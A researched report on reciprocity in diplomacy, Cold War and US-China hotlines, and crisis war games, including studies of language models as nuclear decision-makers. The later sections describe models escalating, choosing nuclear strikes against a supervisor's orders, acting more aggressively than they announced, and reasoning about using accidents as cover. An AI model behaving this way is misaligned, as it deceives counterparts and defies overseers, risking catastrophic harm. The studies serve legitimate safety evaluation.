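Another way to reduce selection bias is to count all reported interactions between countries, hostile and friendly, instead of choosing episodes. Goldstein and Freeman did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China in *Three-Way Street*. Researchers score each event by how cooperative or hostile it was, then add up the scores for each period. This produces a series for each country's behavior toward each of the others, six in all.

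Goldstein and Freeman analyzed the series with vector autoregression, a method that predicts each country's behavior from its own past behavior and that of the others. In a simplified version with two countries, let *U* be the score for American behavior toward the Soviet Union and *S* the score for Soviet behavior toward the United States:

*U* this month = *b* × *U* last month + *c* × *S* last month + other influences

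The number *b* measures routine, or how far Washington continues what it was already doing, and *c* measures reciprocity. If *c* is zero, Soviet behavior last month does not improve the prediction.

Even moderate reciprocity can build on itself. Suppose *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.3 for both countries, and the United States makes a single gesture worth 10 points. The next month, Moscow responds with 3 points while Washington continues at 4, and each then responds to the other. By the time the effect dies away, the Soviet Union has returned about 11 points in total. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weak immediate response need not mean that a gesture has failed.

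Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They described relations in recent decades as improving by two steps forward and one step back. In later work they concluded that the three powers' behavior was a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, and that the links between pairs of powers were uneven. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the same method to 12 pairs of countries and other parties and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict.

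This is better evidence that reciprocity is normal than the episodes are, but it is less informative about whether a deliberate concession will work. Countries return hostility as well as cooperation, so a spiral of escalation would also produce a high value of *c*. The data include only reported events, so they leave out secret letters. If a crisis frightens both governments and one reacts a month before the other, the method will count the second reaction as a response to the first.

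*Assessing the Effectiveness of Diplomatic Strategies*, a quantitative analysis of American–Soviet interactions by Nurullayev and Ray, reaches a less conciliatory conclusion. It finds that the United States tended to achieve better outcomes by making firm military commitments and communicating them clearly than through talks between heads of state. The two findings are compatible because Nurullayev and Ray measured success for the United States rather than reduced tension, and because summit talks are different from unilateral steps.

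### When a rival responds

The five main offers differed in several ways that might explain their results.

| Offer | What the first mover gave up | Could the rival check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | Tests, but not the ability to resume them | Not for small underground tests | Lasted 34 months, then collapsed |
| Kennedy's test suspension, 1963 | Atmospheric tests only | Yes | Matching Soviet steps and a treaty within two months |
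| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 | All tests for about 18 months | For most tests | No American response |
| Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988 | 500,000 troops and six forward tank divisions | Yes, over several months | A year of caution, then a change in American views |
| Bush's tactical weapons cuts, 1991 | Whole classes of short-range weapons | Hardly at all | Matching Soviet pledges in eight days |

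In the two quick successes, in 1963 and 1991, the first mover asked for something the rival was already fairly willing to give. In 1963 both sides could stop atmospheric tests and continue underground, and in 1991 both wanted fewer battlefield weapons in uncertain hands. By 1961, in contrast, the weapons establishments on both sides wanted to test, and in 1985 Gorbachev asked the United States to stop tests that it wanted to carry out. The size of the sacrifice does not distinguish the successes from the failures, since Kennedy's suspension gave up little and got a quick response, while Gorbachev gave up more in 1985 and got none. Verification doesn't distinguish them either, since the fastest exchange had the least verification.

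The quick successes therefore look more like assurance games than prisoner's dilemmas, which would explain why small gestures were enough. A recent scare had also made the leaders worry about a danger other than each other, and they could respond on their own authority without first negotiating a written agreement. The troop cuts of 1988 addressed a harder problem because Washington doubted Soviet aims. Their size, their visibility and the gradual confirmation that Moscow was carrying them out all seem to have mattered.

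Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, but they suggest that an AI developer or government hoping for a quick response should first offer to stop something its rivals would also be relieved to stop. If it starts with the capability they most want, they will probably decline to reciprocate, as the United States did with Gorbachev in 1985.

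## Hotlines and incident agreements, and how they were used in crises

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow typically took six hours to arrive. On October 26 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that proposed a way to end the crisis, and the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode it. Before Kennedy replied, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. When he agreed on October 28 to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he had Moscow radio broadcast his answer because ordinary channels were too slow.

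### The Moscow–Washington line

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed one to American officials. Washington made a formal proposal in April 1962, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed how dangerous delay could be. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, during the exchange of concessions that followed Kennedy's speech at American University.

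The original line carried only text, printed by teletype machines at each end, though it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. The first proposals were for a telephone, but officials preferred text because a leader on the phone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or act on a poor translation, whereas a written message would give both sides time to think. Messages traveled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

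Military operators and translators staff the American end at the Pentagon. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that the line has been tested hourly since 1963. The first American test message was the typing-practice sentence about a quick brown fox, and the Soviet operators sent back a poetic description of the sunset in Moscow. Over the next four years, the line carried some information about Kennedy's assassination and, according to the website The Liberty Incident, New Year's greetings. When a crisis came in 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the terminal was at the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

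### Twenty messages in 1967

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War in which one side used the hotline. The Six-Day War of June 1967 was the first, and its messages are the easiest for researchers to obtain.

Neither Washington nor Moscow used the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, while Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel attacked on June 5. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, sent the first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, and it arrived 12 minutes later. The archive's notes on *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* give 8:57 as the time of President Johnson's reply.

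Little in Kosygin's message needed such speed. He wanted the fighting to end and urged Washington to use its influence on Israel, but proposed no concrete steps. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted the message before the war, partly because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They think Moscow may have been trying to gain time, but allow that Soviet leaders may not have known how far the war had spread.

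The next day, the governments took longer to act than the hotline took to carry their messages. The Soviet leadership settled its position overnight, but about ten hours passed before Kosygin sent it. By the time Johnson's answer reached Moscow, the American and Soviet ambassadors to the United Nations had been meeting in New York for 43 minutes, and the American had to tell his counterpart what Johnson had said. A Soviet deputy foreign minister finally telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming.

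Three other exchanges did more good. Soviet media claimed that American aircraft were taking part in the war, and American diplomats complained through ordinary channels to little effect. Johnson then complained over the hotline, pointing out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow questioned its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that the claim was false, and it disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

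On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson sent aircraft toward the scene and used the hotline to explain why, since Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an American intervention. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message. He passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This was close to the hotline's intended use, which was to let one side explain an alarming movement before the other had to guess at its meaning.

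Kosygin used the same line to make a threat on June 10, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. He wrote that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military," unless Israel stopped. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no threats in his replies. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire and did not intend to occupy Damascus. The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so he also asked Kosygin to contact the Syrian government, and Kosygin did. The fighting ended that day.

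Simon and Simon give most of the credit for this outcome to level-headed American officials. They also point out that the line's speed could be dangerous. A Soviet intelligence officer had been told to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention. If the leaders' exchange had turned hostile that morning, his report would have come too late to influence it.

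### A threat by another route in 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers negotiated a cease-fire that soon broke down. On October 23, Brezhnev (1973), in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, accused Israel of flagrantly violating the cease-fire and asked for joint action. The letter arrived over the hotline at 12:36 p.m. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood Egypt was at fault but would insist that Israel respect the cease-fire. Israeli forces kept advancing after this exchange.

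The most dangerous message came the following night. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and said that Moscow would have to consider acting alone if Washington refused. American records place the message among the Soviet ambassador's exchanges with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and do not mark it as a hotline message. Nixon recalled that words were not getting the American point across and that he wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert." The United States put its forces on alert worldwide that night. Kissinger believed that Moscow was exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal.

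The hotline came back into use after the worst of the crisis had passed. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, sent on October 27, Nixon quoted Brezhnev's threat and explained that Washington had taken it seriously. He also discussed food and blood supplies for a trapped Egyptian army and the nationality of cease-fire observers. Maranzani credits the hotline with easing tension in 1973, but it helped mainly with practical details. It did not prevent the alert, because American officials thought they understood Brezhnev's threat and wanted to answer it with more than words.

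### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The leaders' hotline was poorly suited to routine messages such as missile test notices. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a second link, between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet Ministry of Defense. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, explain that US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centers to also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The final agreement was much narrower. CIA reports from the negotiations indicate that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, although some commentators blamed the Reagan administration.

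Most of the work at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is clerical. Treaties require each side to report events such as missile launches and movements of weapons, and the centers transmit these notifications. The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and the United States and Russia later exchanged more than 25,000 under New START alone. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, officers work in three eight-hour shifts, follow written procedures and always have a Russian speaker on duty. A person at each end tests the line every two hours.

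Staff can also send messages that no treaty requires. On September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell the Russian military that the alert was "not directed at Russia."

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in January 1995, when Russian early-warning radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Norwegian scientists had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. A notice sent to the Russian center would have gone straight to the Defense Ministry, so it might well have prevented the alarm.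 However, the Norwegian notice also reached an official recipient and still did not get to the people who needed it.

The link has outlasted most of the cooperation it was set up to serve. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that the center had been receiving more than 1,000 Russian messages a year. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, officials expected the total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. But Russian officers still answered the regular tests, and Russia still sent occasional notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes that agreement as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension. A more ambitious plan for a joint center to exchange launch data failed amid disputes over missile defense and trust.

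### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels, and required them to keep far enough away from ships they were watching to avoid a collision. The two navies also agreed on signals for announcing maneuvers. Under the agreement, they exchange complaints through naval attachés and meet every year to review what happened.

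The naval historian David Winkler found that incidents fell sharply in number and severity after 1972, according to a book review republished by Khabarhub. He considered the attachés and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability because they kept complaints among naval officers and away from diplomats. The meetings continued after Russia's annexation of Crimea, including one in Moscow in June 2016, according to the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*.

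Dangerous encounters continued, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* notes that Winkler lists more than 300 incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. Better relations may also have contributed to the decline, since Nixon's visit to Moscow in 1972 gave the negotiators a deadline. But one advantage of the agreement over a hotline is that a captain can avoid a collision by following the rules, without telephoning anyone.

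### Unanswered calls to Beijing

Washington and Beijing set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998, one between their defense ministries in 2008 and one for space in 2015. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) records some successes. President Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, General Mark Milley spoke for more than an hour with his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that the American government was stable and would not attack.

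During confrontations with the United States, however, Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to talk. They did not answer American calls in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that when the U.S. military called the hotline, "it just rang." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later.

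The Defense Telephone Link between the defense ministries was no more useful in August 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call within hours, but his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, refused. China's Defense Ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

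Arranging a call on the Defense Telephone Link is slow even when both sides are willing. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, say it requires 48 hours' notice. Fortune instead reports that the other side has at least 48 hours to respond, but that nothing prevents officials from talking at once. In 2023 the obstacle was political, since Wei could have taken the call but chose not to.

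Chinese officials have several reasons not to answer calls during a crisis. One is to protest, and ignoring a call is an easy way to do so. Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official, complained that Beijing opened and closed channels to show pleasure or displeasure. China's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, a military textbook, also advises turning unavoidable crises to political advantage. If Beijing thinks Washington caused the crisis, answering early may look like giving in.

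The Chinese system also delegates little authority. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the United States, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen." Rank can also be an obstacle. In May 2021 Pentagon officials said that China's top military officer had ignored three approaches from Austin's office. The state-run *Global Times* replied that China had offered Austin a conversation with its defense minister, as reported in The San Juan Daily Star.

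Beijing also objects that a working hotline could make it easier for American ships and aircraft to keep operating close to China, when Chinese leaders want them to leave. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that these leaders are wary of anything that might encourage or normalize behavior they consider provocative. The worry is reasonable, because if a reliable hotline halved the danger of each patrol and the United States then flew twice as many, China would face the same total danger and more patrols. But refusing to talk leaves existing patrols more dangerous than they would be with a hotline, and it did not stop the United States from flying them.

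Regular meetings have worked somewhat better. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite it as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in it. Politics has disrupted these meetings too. Chinese officers failed to appear in 2020 after a dispute over the agenda, and Beijing canceled the 2022 talks in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two militaries resumed them in 2024. Delay does less harm to these meetings than to crisis calls, which are usually useless if they come a month late.

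### Lines in South Asia, Syria and cyberspace

India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, whose offices also use it for routine business. On May 10, 2025, after four days of missile, drone and air strikes, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. India's foreign secretary announced that they had agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the cease-fire then held. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, so political leaders may have already made the decision before the call, but the call let the officers in charge of the fighting agree on a time.

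The United States and Russia set up a line in 2015 to keep their forces apart in Syria. American officers used it to warn Russia of a missile strike on a Syrian air base in April 2017, and after the strike Russia announced that it would suspend the arrangement. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a position held by American troops and their Syrian partners. When American officers called, the Russian military said the attackers were not its people, and American aircraft bombed them. The line probably helped prevent a clash between the two regular militaries, but it could not stop an attack by fighters Russia denied responsibility for. A government might also deny responsibility for a private company's AI agents.

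The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began carrying cyber notifications between Washington and Moscow in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. By then Russian intelligence had already stolen Democratic Party emails, and WikiLeaks was publishing them. Moscow denied involvement. The channel could only deliver the threat, and nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the threat changed Russia's behavior.

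### Did the lines prevent anything?

| Case | Who answered, and how fast | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 10, 1967 | Johnson and Kosygin, six messages in about three hours | National leaders | Reassurance about Damascus and a Soviet call to Syria |
| Hotline, October 23, 1973 | Nixon, in 34 minutes | National leader | Promises of restraint, but fighting continued |
| Norwegian rocket notice, 1995 | The Foreign Ministry did not get it to radar staff | No working link to the military | A brief nuclear alarm |
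| Risk reduction center, September 11, 2001 | Russian center received the message | Staff could accept and forward notices | Moscow learned the purpose of the American alert |
| US–China, South China Sea, 2009 | Nobody at first; talks after about 24 hours | Duty staff needed leaders' approval | No help in the first day |
| US–China, after the Capitol attack, 2021 | General Li, in a call of over an hour | Senior officer | American reassurance |
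| US–China, balloon, 2023 | Wei refused the call | Minister | No conversation |
| US–Russia, Syria, 2018 | Russian officers, around the time of the attack | Regular forces only | Russia disowned the attackers |
| India–Pakistan, May 10, 2025 | Directors of operations, the same afternoon | Officers in charge of the fighting | Firing due to stop within 85 minutes |

In 11 Cold War episodes, one side used the hotline. If each episode would have had a 10 percent chance of leading to direct fighting without the hotline, and the hotline halved this risk, the chance of getting through all 11 safely would be 57 percent. If the hotline were useless, the chance would be 31 percent. On these assumptions, the peaceful record is less than twice as likely with an effective hotline as with a useless one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists communication as only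 one reason that Cold War conflicts did not become wars between the superpowers. Leaders also had hours to decide, could keep some distance from their allies' actions and recognized each other's nuclear red lines.

Governments also tend to open lines when they already want to reduce tension. The Incidents at Sea agreement coincided with détente, and the risk reduction centers coincided with the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, so any later fall in the number of incidents might have happened anyway. The contrast between 1995 and 2001 is imperfect too. Relations were good on September 11, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush with an offer of help, so he might not have misread the American alert in any case. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation but admit that there is little public evidence of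 causation. When a notice prevents an alarm, historians usually have no incident to study.

The best evidence that hotline messages had an effect comes from cases where the recipient learned something new and acted on it. Kosygin learned of the *Liberty* attack over the hotline and informed Egypt, and he contacted Damascus after Johnson asked him to. These effects were modest, but the sequence of messages makes a causal link credible. Most of the other episodes have no comparable record.

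### Lines that people answer

Lines that are used routinely tend to be more reliable, but routine use alone does not make a line reliable. Russian officers kept answering the tests every two hours after the invasion of Ukraine, when most other contact had stopped. Chinese staff also answered test calls, but that did not predict what they would do in a crisis. Frequent tests confirm that the equipment works and someone is awake, but not whether that person is allowed to discuss an emergency.

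Delegated authority seems to matter more, and how much is needed depends on what the person who answers has to do. An officer who receives a notice that an alert is not directed at Russia only has to translate it and pass it on, but a Chinese officer who receives a request for a call has to persuade a minister to take it, and the minister's agreement is a political gesture. One-way notices avoid this problem. Beijing doesn't reject them on principle, since its 1996 and 1997 agreements with Russia and three Central Asian countries require the parties to exchange military data and notify each other of measures near their borders.

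Narrow scope and technical staff help for a similar reason. Naval officers can discuss how close two ships came without settling who owns the South China Sea, and duty officers can report a missile test without defending it. Political disputes can still disrupt narrow channels, as the canceled maritime talks and Russia's suspension of New START notifications show. But Russia kept its center staffed after most of the treaty traffic had ended, and the line remained available for an emergency.

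These cases cannot show which feature matters most. The Russian centers are used routinely and have technical staff, a narrow scope and the authority to pass messages on, while the Defense Telephone Link relies on senior officials agreeing to talk. Russia and China also make decisions differently and want different things from Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the AI incident line that American officials announced in September 2026. Copying the Russian arrangement for that line would therefore be sensible but unproven. Even the quickest exchanges between leaders took half an hour or more, which was tolerable when a cease-fire could wait that long.

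## Crisis simulations with human players and language models

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis as often as they like, but they can't rerun the Six-Day War without a hotline to see whether the outcome would have changed. Some have run simulations with human players, and others with language models, which a government or company might ask for advice in a real crisis.

### AI races with human players

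Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams can negotiate each turn, but they commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

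The players in effect had a direct channel open at all times, and they used it. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important AI safety was. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one party with substantial research capacity cheated. Talks held under time pressure near the end of a game usually failed, and hasty agreements often gave way to cyberattacks or military conflict.

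In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams about to deploy their most advanced AI the chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. The rules help explain why. If several teams deploy, the facilitator rolls separately for the safety of each system, and the game ends badly if any of them is unsafe. If two teams deploy systems that each have an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of disaster is 36 percent. A team that delays alone still faces a 20 percent chance of disaster from its rival's system, and it also loses the race.

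In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The facilitators came to think that rivals needed to promise in advance that each government would keep its autonomy, whoever won. Patell and Guest's power shift problem applies to this promise, because the winner could break it once nobody was strong enough to object. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and have no ready solution. The games that went well usually involved cooperation between the governments, and often a pause before the final level of AI.

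These patterns come from the recollections of facilitators who had also helped design the game and decided what players' actions achieved. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and rarely give exact counts. Every game allowed negotiation, so nobody can tell how they would have gone without it. Players also have less reason to keep a promise than governments do. The game ends after a few hours, so nobody can punish a team that cheats in the last turn, and players don't have to live with the outcome. A secret invitation to cheat may also suggest cheating to players who would not otherwise have considered it. The games are therefore better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often one would.

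### Early war games with language models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models may still influence the assessments and options those humans receive.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's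 orders. Models with better reasoning did not avoid the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues were more cautious, writing that model responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario" (quoted in Touchent, 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*).

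### Payne's nuclear crises

For his own study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what it would actually do. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number that the models could not see. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

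Actions matched announcements about 70 percent of the time overall, but only 50 percent of the time for Gemini. Claude's reliability depended on how far the crisis had escalated.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

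An opponent that had tested Claude with small steps, as GRIT recommends, would have found it trustworthy and then been badly surprised. However, part of this pattern may result from how the turns were grouped. Payne appears to have sorted them by the action taken, and an action that goes far beyond its announcement is more likely to fall into a higher group.

In about 650 choices, no model used any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and even then they fought less hard without conceding anything.

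The rules make the lack of concessions less surprising. In each turn, territory shifts toward the side that acts more aggressively, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. A concession therefore loses ground unless the opponent makes an equal one, in which case neither side gains. Apart from mutual destruction, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and theorists expect talk to achieve nothing in that situation. The timing also made reassurance difficult, because a model saw its opponent's announcement only in the next turn, after both had acted.

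Payne considers the related objection that the Cold War setting steered the models. He replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show whether any of them would have made or returned a concession in a game that rewarded mutual restraint.

The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, models looked for ways to exploit the opponent's ignorance. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use its accidental reputation for recklessness to secure territory. A government might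 be tempted to do the same, and an incident channel can correct a false impression only if the side responsible for the accident wants to correct it.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without one, it was so restrained that opponents learned they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from the scenarios'. Still, this is a reason to be careful about attaching an ultimatum to a conciliatory offer, such as a pause that rivals must accept within 48 hours.

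### Games in which cooperation pays

In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models cooperated often, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while Claude was more flexible. The models' refusal to concede in the nuclear games was therefore not due to a general inability to cooperate.

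An adviser that cooperates too readily is also a problem. If several companies took advice from different models, some companies might offer restraint too easily and others might exploit it.

### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each model recommended one course of action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and in some versions added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They gave every model each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

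In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers, whereas Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his games. Part of this gap arises because his figure counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. With a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use at each choice, a game of 31 choices would have a 45 percent chance of nuclear use. The presence of an opponent and the rewards for escalation may account for much of the remaining gap.

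The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences led three models to choose nuclear options more often. Different advice for different countries may be sensible because their situations differ, but different answers to an identical prompt are harder to defend. Answers about escalation differed significantly between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models, compared with 10 pairs on whether to cooperate with arms control agreements.

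Touchent found that the language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches a nuclear attack. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional contest on its final move. Launching guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. When the armed side was certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 percent. With the English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, from the same developer, never launched in that situation in any of the four languages tested.

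GPT-5.2, which had been so restrained in Payne's games without deadlines, launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every language and situation. The decision came in the last round, so the result fits the deadline effect that Payne describes. But Touchent also deliberately left civilians and morality out of the prompt, and told the model that its leaders expected to win. The same version of a model can appear restrained or aggressive depending on the test, and developers replace versions within months, so the percentages in these studies are poor predictors of what a model would advise in a future crisis.

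### When a machine reads the message first

These tendencies could affect a crisis even if no model controls a weapon or a training run. Officials might ask a model to translate a rival's message, summarize it or judge whether it is sincere. The model may then interpret a conciliatory signal before any leader sees it.

Models in Payne's games sometimes misread restraint. Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve might be weakening, shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going beyond its announcements to poor judgment or poor control, and did not consider that it might be deliberate. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence that models assessing an unfolding conflict did not automatically predict catastrophe and paid attention to accidental routes to a wider war, such as a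 stray missile that draws in an ally. Assessing a conflict is closer to an analyst's work than choosing a nuclear strike is, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell a sincere offer from a trick.

The risk of error could add up over a conversation. Suppose a model had interpreted the six messages that Johnson and Kosygin exchanged on June 10, 1967, with a 10 percent chance of a serious mistake in each and nobody checking the originals. The chance of interpreting all six without a serious mistake would have been 53 percent. The two sides might also use different models, or the same model in different languages. Touchent did not test Chinese, so it is unclear whether a model would interpret a crisis differently in Chinese than in English.

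None of these studies placed a model between two human leaders, so they don't show how much a leader would rely on the model's interpretation of a message. The precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking anyway. The original message should reach the leader along with any summary. Staff can ask several models the same question several times, with the possible answers in a different order each time, and treat disagreement as a warning that the message is ambiguous. The sender can also test a draft on several models before sending it and rewrite any sentence that one of them labels as a threat.

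## What AI developers have promised one another, and what they did

In the Intelligence Rising games, no team accepted the offer to delay its most advanced AI for safety reasons. Real AI companies have delayed training runs and releases several times, but mostly after accidents. They have also been making promises to their rivals since 2018, but for most of these promises, each company judges for itself whether it has kept them.

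### Early promises, 2018 to 2024

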